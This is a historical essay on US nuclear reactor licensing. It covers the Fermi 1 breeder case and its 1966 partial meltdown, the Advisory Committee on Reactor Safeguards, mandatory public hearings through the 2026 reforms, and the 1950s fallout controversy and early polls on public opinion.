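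The commissioners upheld the permit in December 1958. They found that nobody had yet positively established that a fast breeder of this type and size could run without a credible possibility of a significant release. But they also found "reasonable assurance" that the reactor would be able to run at Lagoona Beach without undue risk. The two findings are consistent only if the second is a forecast. Sigal objected that the AEC's rule required the assurance at the time of the permit. In their final decision of May 1959, the commissioners added that they had found this assurance "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit".

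### The courts

On 10 June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal. Judge Henry Edgerton held that the AEC needed to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. He added that Congress had not meant reactors to be built near so many people without "compelling reasons". Judge Warren Burger dissented. He thought the AEC had to be free to proceed step by step in such an uncertain field, and he refused to believe that it would compromise its safety judgement to rescue investors. The court ordered work to stop within fifteen days, but the company obtained a stay and kept building while it and the government appealed. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, described the ruling as a substantial legal restriction on private reactors.

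The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision on 12 June 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the AEC's rule called for two findings, the first on only the "general type" of reactor, which could rest on incomplete information, and the second on the final design. He thought this sensible because reactors were changing so fast that a problem might be solved "in the very process of construction itself". The AEC had used the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and the Joint Committee had never asked it to stop. Brennan also found nothing in the law that required compelling reasons for a site near a city.

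Brennan also answered the argument about money by pointing to 1954, when industry witnesses complained to Congress that a company might build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it, and Congress left the bill unchanged. The AEC could therefore refuse permission, and both the AEC and the company conceded that the agency could not legally consider the investment.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, replied that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be "on the side of the applicant" and against the public. He wrote that this momentum came both from the wish to save the investment and from agencies' reluctance to be the architect of a "white elephant". He relied on a 1954 Senate exchange. Hubert Humphrey had proposed an amendment to prevent such pressure, but withdrew it when the bill's manager, Bourke Hickenlooper, assured him that a permit and a licence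 were "the same thing". Brennan read the exchange as being about hearings and notices, not about how much proof of safety a permit required.

Brennan read the law better, since two separate approvals would have little purpose if the first had to settle everything. But Douglas was predicting how the AEC would behave, and an agency that can refuse the second approval may still not do so. The AEC's conduct gave his prediction some support. Before the vote, Strauss had promised to attend the groundbreaking, and the AEC had signed a contract during the hearing. However, only one of the three commissioners who upheld the permit in 1959 had voted for it in 1956, and later commissioners would have less of their own reputation at stake.

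The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe. The AEC eventually let it run, under the name Fermi 1, but that does not settle the question either, because the AEC would have granted the licence whether the company had solved the problems or the commissioners had given in to pressure.

### The meltdown of October 1966

On 5 October 1966 Fermi 1 was running at about 30 per cent of full power when radiation alarms went off and the operators shut it down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. According to Touran (2022), something underneath them had blocked 97 per cent of their coolant.

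A piece of zirconium that had broken off a cone-shaped flow guide below the core caused the meltdown. Builders had added the zirconium in 1959 to protect the reactor if it lost all its coolant flow and the core melted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* adds that engineers later decided a complete loss of flow was impossible, so the part had never been needed. The company removed the remaining zirconium and did not replace it.

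Before the accident, in June and August 1966, instruments showed that the sodium leaving some assemblies was far too hot, in some cases by nearly 50 per cent. The staff suspected a blockage, moved some of the assemblies and raised the power to investigate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* also faults the design reviewers, who could have prevented the accident by considering what would happen if the zirconium came loose.

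The accident injured nobody, and Michigan News Source, citing the NRC, reports no elevated radiation outside the plant. The reactor restarted several years later and closed permanently in 1972. Two assemblies partly melted. That damage does not support the slogan "We Almost Lost Detroit", which the campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2016) uses to recall the accident, but it also does not show what a wider blockage would have done.

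The accident supports the critics' caution. The public came to no harm, as the AEC's defenders can point out, but the commissioners had promised to settle the safety questions before the reactor ran, and both the company's designers and the AEC's reviewers missed a basic fault in the cooling. The accident gives less support to the remedy the unions wanted, a full safety finding before construction. The zirconium was installed two years after the hearing ended, so a stricter finding at the permit stage would probably have missed it. The accident also doesn't show that the investment had made refusal impossible, since nobody had foreseen this fault and then overlooked it to save the money.

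The accident best fits what Brooks wrote in 1956 about surprises in trivial details. The Safeguards Committee had asked about unstable chain reactions and melted fuel falling together, but the cause was a loose piece of metal. EBR-II would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because only a prototype with the same flow guide could have failed in the same way. But the most cautious members of the committee had wanted a full-size prototype in the Idaho desert, where this accident could have happened far from Detroit.

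## The expert committee that reviewed every application

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the AEC to obtain the Safeguards Committee's review and make its advice public, but gave the committee no power to stop a reactor. The AEC had earlier tried to keep the committee's letter on the Detroit breeder private.

### What the 1957 law required

The law allowed the committee up to fifteen members, who served four-year terms. They had to review every application for a power or testing reactor, and any other research reactor application that the AEC referred to them. They also advised on the hazards of existing reactors and on proposed safety standards. The AEC had to put their report on each application in the public record, except for any classified passages.

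Bowen and colleagues trace these provisions to a study that the Joint Committee's staff published in 1957. The staff did not accept the AEC's argument about candour, because they thought it unreasonable to expect that experts would change their findings just because the public could read them. They added that a published report would give people at a hearing something to cross-examine witnesses about. Hubert Yount, an insurance executive, supported the committee but feared that public controversy would discourage people from joining it.

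### Members and working methods

Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) have come from universities, industry, government and the national laboratories, according to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023). They served part-time, and because the field was small, some probably had ties to the projects they reviewed. The letters in NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985) show that Rogers McCullough, the chairman until 1960, took no part in the reviews of a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, and that T. J. Thompson, a later chairman, took no part in the review of an Air Force reactor. The letters do not give their reasons.

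The committee usually had a written evaluation from the AEC's hazards staff as well as the applicant's own report. A few members met the applicant, often at the site, before the full committee met for two or three days. The committee then sent the AEC's chairman a letter, often only a page or two long.

The committee could be blunt. In February 1960 it sent the AEC a list of questions about a test reactor at Hanford and admitted it did not understand the designers' analysis of a broken pressure tube. It asked the designers to measure whether steam bubbles could strengthen the chain reaction. It also wanted operators to raise reactivity at only a quarter of the maximum rate during a long trial period. By May the designers were settling most of these points, but the committee remained sceptical about the automatic controls.

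The public could read the committee's conclusions but not hear the arguments behind them. In August 1966 the committee reminded the AEC, in *PL-89-487, Amending Section 3 of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1966), that it held all its discussions in private. It began holding public meetings in 1973.

### Why Congress let it skip routine amendments

The AEC interpreted the 1957 law to cover changes to existing permits and licences as well as new applications. Companies often had to amend their permits during construction, and even a minor change to a technical specification could lead to a full review.

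Two staff studies in 1961 looked for a remedy. The Joint Committee's staff found that applicants had to satisfy the AEC and then present the same material to the Safeguards Committee, and that no technically qualified body was deciding which cases deserved this second review. The AEC's staff wanted to waive the Safeguards Committee's review of any application that raised no substantial new safety issue. They also wanted the committee to get its information mainly from the AEC's staff, with applicants only clarifying points.

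Frank Gifford, then the committee's chairman, told Congress in 1962 that the members did not want to consider every change "down to the thread of every nut and bolt". But he thought nobody could yet judge the consequences of even fairly small changes, and he wanted the committee to see all the substantial ones. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, proposed letting the committee itself decide which applications to review. He argued that the committee would be a doubtful check on the AEC's staff if the staff could choose when the committee reviewed their work.

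Congress made a smaller change. Since August 1962 the committee has had to review an amendment only if the commissioners think it advisable, but it must still review every new application. Kennedy's proposal did not settle who should decide when a review is unnecessary, and Congress would face that question again.

### Whether its advice changed designs

The committee's letters on Piqua are the clearest evidence that the committee changed a plant. The city wanted a 45.5-megawatt (thermal) reactor that used an organic liquid to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. In November 1958 the committee called the site unsuitable because it was in an urban area with no exclusion zone, the weather and water conditions were bad for dispersing radioactive material, and the organic liquid could burn.

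The project's sponsors then proposed a new site about a quarter of a mile from the populated area, with an unconventional containment. In January 1959 the committee wrote that the plant would not be "without undue public hazard" until the sponsors replaced this containment with "a more substantial and dependable system". They revised the design. By July the committee was satisfied that the containment would be adequate and leak little enough, and it advised that construction could go ahead.

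Both the site and the containment changed after the committee objected to them. But the AEC's hazards staff were reviewing the same plans, so the committee may not deserve all the credit. The AEC also owned this reactor, which made the advice easier to enforce than it would have been against a reluctant private company.

When the reactor was ready to run in May 1961, the committee passed it with little comment. It wrote that the questions in its earlier letters "have now been resolved" and suggested only that the operators inspect a sample of the fuel each time they replaced part of it. The committee had dealt with the main problems two years earlier, so the short letter is not a sign of a careless review. But the committee did not explain how the questions had been resolved, so a resident of Piqua could not have judged the answers from the letter.

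Connecticut Yankee was a much larger plant, at 1,473 thermal megawatts, and its site did not meet the AEC's distance criteria. The committee accepted the site in a short letter, *Report on Proposed Haddam-Neck Site for Connecticut Yankee Atomic Power Company* (1963), on condition that the company provided adequate containment and other engineered safeguards. In a second report, in February 1964, the committee became the first to require a study of control rod ejection, an accident in which the housing around a control rod breaks and the pressure inside the reactor shoots the rod out of the core. The sudden loss of a neutron absorber could cause a runaway like the one at SL-1.

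The industry had doubts about this danger. The older Yankee plant in Massachusetts had rod housings tested to 5,000 pounds per square inch, and *An Analysis of the Rod Ejection Accident in the Yankee Reactor* called such a failure "virtually incredible". But the plant still changed how it used its rods so that ejecting one would add less reactivity. Nuclear News credits the committee's 1964 report with design changes in large reactors generally. Some designers limited how much reactivity each rod controlled, and those working on boiling-water reactors added a mechanical restraint.

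Designs did change, but the committee was probably not the only cause. Three years before the report, the SL-1 accident had shown how dangerous moving a single control rod could be, and the AEC had already promised that no future reactor would go critical when one rod moved.

The committee had slower results with emergency planning. In April 1966 it suggested that the AEC review whether its Idaho test station needed evacuation plans for a wider area (ACRS 1966). It also pressed for a general study of emergency plans, and recommended one at a meeting with the commissioners on 10 March 1967, according to the AEC's *Emergency Plans and Procedures*. The AEC's staff did not propose a rule on the contents of such plans until 1970, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

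In April 1975 the committee was still dissatisfied. It told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that different plants would take similar protective actions at very different dose rates, and that planners lacked an adequate range of accident scenarios to prepare for.

The committee got a new containment design at Piqua within months but waited about four years for a proposed rule on emergency plans. This was probably because Piqua's sponsors could not expect to build until they had satisfied the committee, while no company's project depended on the general rule.

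### What the committee could not do

The 1985 compilation contains more than 1,000 reports. In its foreword David Ward, then the committee's chairman, wrote that they included statements of approval, often with caveats, for the licences of "every plant in the nation". He called most of the reports mundane and conceded that a few "may have been unwise". This record of approvals could mean the committee settled problems before it approved a plant, as at Piqua, or that it seldom opposed the industry.

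The committee's approval was not always the hardest test for a proposed reactor. In July 1964, the committee was satisfied that the Malibu reactor, planned for a canyon west of Los Angeles, would be adequately protected if the company met certain conditions. Opponents then contested the project, partly over its earthquake design, and it was never built.

The members also had little time. The AEC's staff warned in 1961 against overloading people whose main jobs were elsewhere, and today's members are limited to 130 days of work a year. They cannot repeat an applicant's analysis in that time, so they have to choose which parts to question.

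The committee also depended on others for evidence. It had no laboratory of its own, and its reviews relied on the applicant's reports, the AEC staff's evaluation and sometimes comments from the Weather Bureau. It could ask for better evidence, and in September 1957 it advised the AEC that three new features of the Yankee plant's design would need extensive investigation: neutron absorbers dissolved in the water, deliberate boiling in the core and a large build-up of plutonium. According to the committee's letter of February 1960, the solutions to the first two problems came from the applicant's own final hazards report.

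Sometimes the evidence needed to settle a question did not exist. At Malibu, consultants disagreed about how high a tsunami might be, and the committee said it was "not prepared to resolve the conflicting opinions". It asked the company to put the emergency power supply high enough to stay dry and to waterproof the vital parts, which was good advice that did not depend on knowing the exact height of the wave.

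The AEC could reject the committee's advice, and the NRC still can. Publishing the advice makes this harder, because the commissioners have to disagree with their experts in public. In 2023 the committee reported that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85 per cent of that year's recommendations in full and the rest in part. This shows that the agency listens, but minor corrections and major design changes count equally in that figure.

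### How much time its reviews take

In April 2026, Bowen and colleagues at Columbia University estimated how much the committee's reviews had slowed the licensing of new reactors since 2000. They measured the time between the NRC staff's advanced draft safety evaluation and the committee's report.

| Type of approval | Number | Total months | Months for the committee's review | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
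| Early site permit, for a location only | 6 | 45 on average | 2.4 on average | 5.3 per cent |
| Combined licence, to build and operate | 8 | 85 on average | 2.5 on average | 2.9 per cent |
| Construction permit | 2 | About 24 and 14 | 3.1 and 1.4 | 12.7 and 9.8 per cent |

This gives a range of about 3 to 11 per cent if the two construction permits are averaged, but the true delay could be longer or shorter. The measure leaves out work before the advanced draft, and the South Texas project alone had 22 subcommittee meetings. It also leaves out most of the time the staff spent responding to the committee. Including that time raises the share for the Grand Gulf site permit to between 16 and 24 per cent. But dropping the committee's review would save no time if a project's separate environmental review was going to finish later.

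The cost is harder to estimate. Dividing the committee's yearly budget by the number of its reports gives $183,000 to $245,000 per report, but this average treats a short review the same as one that takes dozens of meetings. It also excludes the time applicants and NRC staff spend preparing, which may cost at least as much.

### The case for a narrower role

In 1957 the AEC had few reviewers and every reactor was new. The NRC now has decades of experience with water-cooled plants, and a company may apply to build a design the committee has already examined. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, calls the committee's reviews "often redundant" and says they add little safety for the burden they impose. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), an advocacy group, wants the NRC's commissioners to focus the committee on novel issues that matter for safety, and the committee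 to merge duplicate meetings.

The two construction permits support part of this argument. Both were for Kairos Power reactors of the same type. The first needed about 53 hours of subcommittee meetings and the second about 19. The committee was already spending less time on a familiar design, although the law still required it to write a report.

New designs, however, can raise safety questions. In 2020 the committee found that NuScale's small reactor could operate without undue risk, but it also identified unresolved problems. One was that water containing too little boron, a neutron absorber, might restart the chain reaction after a shutdown. NuScale changed the design before applying for approval of a more powerful version, which the committee then recommended. Many companies now propose reactors cooled by sodium, helium or molten salt, with which the NRC has far less experience.

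Bowen and colleagues agree that unnecessary reviews should be optional, but like Kennedy in 1962, they want the committee to decide which ones to decline. In 1974 the AEC asked Congress to let the AEC's commissioners decide, and a year later the NRC asked Congress to let the committee decide. Congress passed neither proposal. Bowen and colleagues think the commissioners have less technical knowledge than the committee and would rely on staff who might prefer to avoid the committee's scrutiny. Their backgrounds are mixed on this question, since Meserve is a former chairman of the NRC and both Bowen and Ponangi have held fellowships at the Nuclear Innovation Alliance.

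They also worry about political pressure. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner without giving a cause, and commissioners have told Congress they fear more dismissals. If the commissioners could decide when the committee reviewed a reactor, the White House might in effect make that decision.

There is a strong case for ending automatic review of repeated designs. The case for letting the commissioners choose which applications the committee reviews is weaker, because Congress wrote the committee into law after the AEC had kept the committee's advice private.

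### The committee's legal position in 2026

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the minimum the law requires and to focus its reviews on "unique, novel, and noteworthy" issues. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and in June 2026 the committee still had a legal duty to review new applications. But the order did affect reviews that only the NRC's own rules required. The NRC cited it when exempting the Perry and Clinton plants from committee review of their licence renewals. The committee had reviewed all 89 renewals that NRC staff had approved by July 2025.

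The statutory duty therefore matters more than it did before the order. If Congress repealed the duty and left the order in place, the legal minimum for new reactors would be zero committee reviews.

The committee has also narrowed its own work. On 5 June 2026, its chairman, Gregory Halnon, told the commissioners that one member with the right expertise now recommends whether the committee should review a document (NRC, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026). Previously, every member read the document first. He said the committee made independent decisions within limits set by the law, the order and the commissioners' expectations. He described the committee as "not a gate that you have to go through".

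Dave Petti, the vice-chairman, told the same meeting that many applications lacked detailed analysis, even compared with the early safety reports for plants now running. He expected the first operating licences for new types of reactor to need more intense reviews than their construction permits had. The AEC had also put off its hardest questions about the Detroit breeder until the operating licence.

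## Public hearings and licensing boards

The Safeguards Committee questioned applicants in private. At a public hearing, witnesses answer similar questions under rules borrowed from the courts. Each side can see the other's evidence and cross-examine its witnesses, and whoever presides must decide from the resulting record. Cross-examination can expose a weak assumption, or a disagreement that a two-page letter leaves out, but it cannot supply missing data. It works best when a participant has both a reason to disagree and enough knowledge to do it well. The unions that opposed the Detroit breeder had a reason to disagree but did not have their own expert.

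### A hearing even if nobody objects

Under the 1954 Act, the AEC had to hold a hearing only if someone whose interests were at stake asked for one. In the Detroit case, it issued the permit first and gave objectors thirty days to request a hearing. After the dispute over that permit, Senator Anderson suggested a hearing on every reactor.

William Mitchell, the AEC's general counsel, tried to keep Congress from making hearings compulsory. In December 1956 he persuaded the commissioners to publish the staff's reasons for each permit before issuing it, so that objectors could ask for a hearing in time. He thought this would give the public nearly as much information as a hearing would. He also warned that a hearing requirement would be hard to repeal even after it had stopped being useful, and Congress has kept the one it passed for 69 years.

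Lawyers at a University of Michigan workshop, most of them connected with the atomic industry, recommended formal hearings on all power reactors, but only while the industry was still developing. David Toll of the Joint Committee's staff cited their recommendation in his March 1957 study of AEC licensing. Toll expected more hearings to make hazard assessments more objective and raise public confidence, but acknowledged that they would burden scarce technical staff. Anderson introduced his bill about a week after the study.

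Section 7 of *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957), the Price-Anderson Act, required the Atomic Energy Commission to hold a hearing "on each application" for a power or testing reactor, after thirty days' notice, even if no one objected. Each reactor therefore needed two hearings, one for its construction permit and one for its operating licence.

Bowen and colleagues quote the Joint Committee's reason for public hearings, that "full, free, and frank discussion in public" was the surest way to make reactors safe and keep the public informed. The members wanted the AEC's staff and the applicant to explain themselves in language a layman could follow. They also hoped that preparing to do so would make both reconsider questions they thought they had settled.

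### How a hearing worked

The applicant, the AEC's staff and the Safeguards Committee settled their main technical disagreements in informal meetings before the AEC published its notice. After that, Harold Price's licensing staff was a party to the case, like the applicant and anyone who intervened, and could discuss the merits with the examiner or the commissioners only on the public record. In late 1959, after courts had overturned other agencies' licensing decisions because of private contacts, the AEC applied a similar rule to outsiders.

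At the hearing, the applicant and the staff presented their evidence, at first mostly in writing. The staff based its testimony on its safety analysis, which stayed out of the public record. A hearing examiner presided. Samuel Jensch, a lawyer who came from the Federal Power Commission in 1958, was the only examiner until mid-1960. The examiner's decision became final after twenty days unless a party appealed or the commissioners chose to review it. Price could issue the permit or licence only if the decision was favourable.

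### The hearings of 1957 to 1962

The Detroit breeder was the only contested reactor case between September 1957 and the summer of 1962, and the unions had intervened in it before the new rule took effect. In every other case, the only parties were the AEC staff and the applicant, and they already agreed that the AEC should approve the application.

The hearings were short. By February 1961, no construction permit had needed more than three days of hearings, and operating licences had taken between one and eight. The delays came between sessions. With no opponent to question the witnesses, Jensch questioned them himself. He was not an engineer and could not consult the AEC's engineers in private, so when he was in doubt, he sent the question back to the experts. In 1960, the owners of the Yankee plant proposed some minor design changes after the Safeguards Committee had approved its operation.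 The staff testified that the changes did not affect safety, but Jensch suspended the hearing until the committee had reviewed them, which took 45 days.

The AEC's lawyers increased the number of hearings by deciding that amendments to permits and licences needed them too. They worried that a company could otherwise leave a difficult question out of its application and bring it in later as an amendment. The AEC began to relax this requirement in November 1960, in a case about General Electric's small boiling-water reactor at Vallecitos, California. Jensch had approved a change to the licence but barred the company from altering the design or operating limits again without permission. General Electric appealed, and the commissioners decided that the company could make changes without permission if they stayed within the licence's technical specifications and raised no safety question that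 the AEC had not reviewed. The AEC later made this a general regulation.

None of the uncontested hearings is known to have stopped a plant or changed a major part of its design. Their visible effects were extra reviews and licence conditions, as at Yankee and Vallecitos. Some applicants may have improved their plans because they knew they would have to defend them in public, as the Joint Committee had hoped. But the record would not show improvements made before the hearing.

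### Two studies in 1961

By 1960 companies and lawyers were complaining that the AEC ran its hearings like trials, even when nobody disagreed. One legal scholar said the agency suffered from "due processitis". Once the AEC announced a hearing, the rules also barred the commissioners from discussing the case in private with Price's engineers, who reviewed the reactors. The commissioners had to rely instead on other lawyers and on divisions that mainly did other work.

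The AEC and the Joint Committee's staff each published a study in early 1961, and they disagreed about what was wrong. Commissioner Loren Olson, a lawyer who supervised the AEC's study, thought there were too many hearings. He wanted the AEC to be able to skip the second hearing when a reactor raised no substantial new safety question. He saw no need for technical experts on the bench because, in his view, an examiner's job was to weigh the evidence, not add to it.

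The Joint Committee's staff thought the most serious fault was that no technically qualified body checked the conclusions of the AEC's staff. They wrote that a review that reached the wrong result was "not satisfactory simply because it satisfies due process".

Those who wanted technically trained examiners had the better argument for uncontested cases. A judge can manage without technical training when each side's experts point out the other's mistakes. In uncontested hearings the experts on both sides agreed, so any mistake they shared would pass unless the examiner noticed it.

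| Plan | Who would hear a case | Who would choose them | Could the commissioners overturn the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC study, 1961 | One examiner, a lawyer | The AEC | Yes |
| Joint Committee staff study, 1961 | A full-time board of two technical experts and one expert in hearings | The president | No |
| Law of August 1962 | Three-member boards, set up as needed, with two technical experts on each | The AEC | Yes |

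William Berman and Lee Hydeman, two former AEC lawyers, went further and proposed a separate agency for regulation. President Kennedy disagreed, saying there was a "fair balance" between promotion and regulation, and few of the people the Joint Committee consulted supported a separate agency. The AEC had already made a smaller separation in March 1961, when Price became director of regulation and began reporting directly to the commissioners instead of the general manager.

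The compromise on boards began at a Joint Committee session in June 1961. The committee's staff director, James Ramey, got Olson to confirm that the AEC had given its examiner a technical assistant, then asked half-jokingly what would happen if the AEC gave him another and "called it a Board". Olson replied that the idea had "a lot of merit", provided the board stayed under the commissioners' authority. The Joint Committee gave up its demand for independence on those terms.

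### The 1962 amendments

The 1962 law required the AEC to hold a hearing on every construction permit. The AEC could issue an operating licence without a hearing if it gave thirty days' notice and nobody affected requested one. An amendment needed no advance notice if the AEC found that it involved "no significant hazards consideration".

In 1962 Congress kept the automatic hearing for the construction permit, when the design was least complete. After that, the public might never hear the full safety finding discussed unless somebody requested a later hearing. But a refusal costs least before construction starts, so an early hearing had a better chance of affecting the outcome.

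The first panel of board members had fifteen people, eleven of them technical. The technical members included Warren Nyer, who had helped start the SPERT tests, and two former members of the Safeguards Committee. They could follow a reactor analysis in a way that Jensch could not. But at least five of the eleven worked at AEC laboratories or for the contractor that ran the AEC's Idaho tests. Much of the expertise the boards added therefore came from institutions that depended on the agency whose staff the boards were checking.

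### Whether the hearings tested anything

Supporters of the hearings could point out that, before 1957, the AEC had approved reactors without explaining its decisions to anyone outside the agency. The hearings required its staff to give reasons in public and answer questions from someone outside the licensing division. They also created a record of what the AEC had believed about a plant, which would be available if the plant later failed.

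Price had predicted in 1956 that compulsory hearings would waste time on pro forma proceedings, and he was largely right about uncontested cases. An applicant went to a hearing only after satisfying the reviewers, so the hearing recorded an agreement reached elsewhere. The record was also incomplete, because it left out the staff's own analysis and the informal meetings where people had argued.

The hearings were more useful as publicity than as a test of evidence. The Detroit case came closer to testing the evidence because someone contested the permit. The case also put on record expert doubts that the AEC had tried to keep confidential, but the commissioners upheld that permit too.

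### The mandatory hearing since 2024

The NRC inherited the hearing requirement in 1975. For decades it used hearings in uncontested cases to check whether its staff's completed review of the application was adequate. This gave the hearing some of the purpose that the Joint Committee's staff had wanted for it in 1961. In recent years the commissioners presided themselves, then began deciding from written submissions alone. The public could read the documents but could not speak.

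The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* estimates that an uncontested hearing takes one to two person-years of NRC staff time for an early site permit and three to four for a combined licence, and expects applicants to spend about the same amount of time. In 2007, an NRC task force recommended that the agency ask Congress to abolish the requirement to hold these hearings.

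Congress instead set deadlines in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up reactor licensing. The act required the NRC to finish any hearings on certain applications within two years of accepting them. Executive Order 14300 also directed the agency to streamline the process. In April 2026, the NRC loosened its procedural rules in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), and in June it replaced the old kind of hearing.

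The Federal Register's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) sets out the new hearing format, which resembles a town meeting. NRC staff hold the meeting near the proposed site about thirty days after accepting a complete application. The applicant may speak for up to half an hour. Members of the public then have up to three hours for questions and comments, with a limit of five minutes per person. They can send written comments for two more weeks.

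The NRC argues that the reasons for the 1957 rule no longer apply. The regulator no longer promotes nuclear power, the industry has 94 reactors running, and anyone can read most licensing documents online. The NRC also points out that Toll's study supported letting people give their views early without the burden of a contested case. The new hearing does this better than the old one. But thirty days into a review, the staff has not finished its safety evaluation, so the hearing can no longer serve as a check on it. The industry's experience is also a weaker reason to drop the old rule when a reactor is of a new type.

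A rule the NRC completed in October aims to finish most contested cases in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an objection, rather than after the staff finishes its review. This should save months, but opponents may have to argue their case before they see the staff's conclusions.

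In November 2026 the House passed a bill to abolish the mandatory hearing, as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* reports. A companion bill would let the Safeguards Committee decline reviews that do not merit its attention, much as General Electric's lawyer proposed in 1962. Democrats supported most of the package in subcommittee but said their support depended on protecting the NRC's independence, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026).

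Third Way's *The NRC Needs Congress to Cut the Red Tape on Licensing Hearings* calls compulsory hearings "often performative" and cites a former NRC executive director who said that abolishing them would not affect anyone who wanted to request a hearing. That is true of the bill, which keeps the right to request one. But nobody outside the AEC contested a new application for almost five years after the 1957 Act. If hearings had been held only on request, the AEC might have licensed the country's first power reactors without any.

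## Fallout, fear of radiation and public opinion

Between the autumn of 1957 and the summer of 1962, Americans argued bitterly about radiation, but almost nobody contested a reactor application. They were worried about fallout, the radioactive dust that bomb tests scatter. This fear, along with the memory of Hiroshima, might seem to explain why the government reviewed reactors before one had failed.

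### The Lucky Dragon and the fallout dispute

Before 1954, few Americans worried about radiation except as a danger of nuclear war. Shoe shops used X-ray machines to fit customers, and as late as 1953 a company advertised contraceptive jelly containing radium. In May 1953, a Nevada bomb test spread radioactive dust as far as St. George, Utah. The AEC told residents to stay indoors, and farmers reported heavy losses of sheep, but the public reaction was mild.

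On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. The AEC at first called the test "routine". Dangerous fallout covered a strip about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. A Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, was 80 to 90 miles from the explosion, and radioactive ash fell on its crew. The men suffered burns, nausea and hair loss. One died that September, probably of hepatitis from a blood transfusion for radiation sickness.

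Finer dust travelled around the world. The most worrying substance in it was strontium-90, which resembles calcium chemically, so people who swallow it store it in their bones. In early 1955 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent study of radiation, expecting it to support the agency. The more than one hundred scientists who worked on it reported on 12 June 1956. They found that Americans received much less radiation from fallout than from X-rays or natural sources. But they concluded that even small doses cause some genetic mutations, that the damage accumulates, and that it may not appear for generations. They wrote of all exposures, "From the point of view of genetics, they are all bad." They were less worried about power plants and thought a major accident "highly unlikely in a properly designed reactor".

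Journalists concentrated on the bad news. *McCall's* magazine ran the cover line "Radioactivity Is Poisoning Your Children". Doctors complained that patients were refusing necessary X-rays. The Joint Committee held long public hearings on fallout in May and June 1957. Scientists at the hearings largely agreed that any dose could cause mutations, but disagreed about whether small doses caused cancer. The disagreement mattered because a tiny risk to each person, multiplied by the world's population, could mean thousands of deaths.

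The nuclear powers tested more bombs in 1958 than in any earlier year. By early 1959 the strontium-90 in New York City's soil had risen sevenfold since 1954, and some Minnesota wheat exceeded the recommended limit. That March, Senator Clinton Anderson released letters showing that the Defense Department thought fallout stayed in the stratosphere for about two years, while the AEC had been saying seven. Commissioner Willard Libby replied that his own estimate was now four, and that the difference mattered little. This was largely true of strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, so about 95 per cent would remain after two years and 85 per cent after seven. But shorter-lived substances would have been more radioactive when they reached the ground, and the government had kept the new estimate secret. At further Joint Committee hearings in May, scientists testified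 that fallout came down faster than the AEC had assumed and was heaviest in the northern temperate zone.

The dispute damaged trust in the AEC more than it changed reactor safety. Five days after Anderson released the letters, the surgeon general published a report by outside advisers who called it "unwise" for one agency to both promote and regulate atomic energy. Later that year, President Eisenhower reduced the AEC's role in judging fallout. Public concern faded after the 1963 treaty that ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere.

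### What people told pollsters about reactors

Fear of fallout did not at first extend to power plants. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), the NRC's history of the years after 1962, collects several early polls, and HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* gives others from the Roper Center's archive.

| Date | Question or subject | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
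| February 1956 | A nuclear plant in one's own community | 69 per cent had "no fear" | 20 per cent were apprehensive |
| 1957 | Whether nuclear power would help mankind | 20 per cent were almost sure of great benefits, 56 per cent thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely | 14 per cent doubted or denied that people would use it wisely |
| Spring 1960 | "Atomic power should be used to produce electricity" | 64 per cent | 6 per cent |
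| About 1960 | The Indian Point plant, asked of people in its region | 63 per cent thought it a "good idea" | 12 per cent had reservations |
| 1964 | Whether nuclear power would prove a benefit or a curse to mankind | 45 per cent said a benefit | 28 per cent said a curse |

The poll questions differ too much to show a trend. Respondents in 1964 seem the most worried, but some may have been thinking of weapons, since the public tends to confuse nuclear weapons with nuclear power, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Cognition*. Consolidated Edison paid for the Indian Point poll and had an interest in the result.

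Even so, these numbers show little sign of a public demand for stricter licensing. Support was also shallow. In the spring of 1960, 30 per cent of people gave neither a positive nor a negative answer. In a 1965 survey that Walker reports, 60.5 per cent of people in Buchanan, New York, where Indian Point was running, favoured nuclear power and 3 per cent opposed it. In Atlanta, which had no plant, 45.3 per cent were in favour and 7.7 per cent against, leaving almost half with no clear view.

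Newspapers and magazines also covered nuclear energy favorably. In 1958 *National Geographic* acknowledged that it was expensive and possibly hazardous, but promised readers "a vastly different and better tomorrow". The trade journal *Nucleonics* later wrote that the industry had not expected public acceptance to be a significant problem.

### What came before the fallout scare

Timing is stronger evidence than the polls that reactor safety reviews did not begin as a response to public fear of fallout. Teller's committee began reviewing reactors in 1947, seven years before the Bravo test. The AEC was asking for written hazards reports by 1951, and the college reactor in North Carolina had passed its review and started up by September 1953. Eisenhower asked Congress to let companies own reactors in February 1954, a few weeks before Bravo. The Safeguards Committee wrote its letter expressing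 doubts about the Detroit breeder in June 1956, six days before the National Academy published its report, and the letter was about unstable chain reactions and melting fuel.

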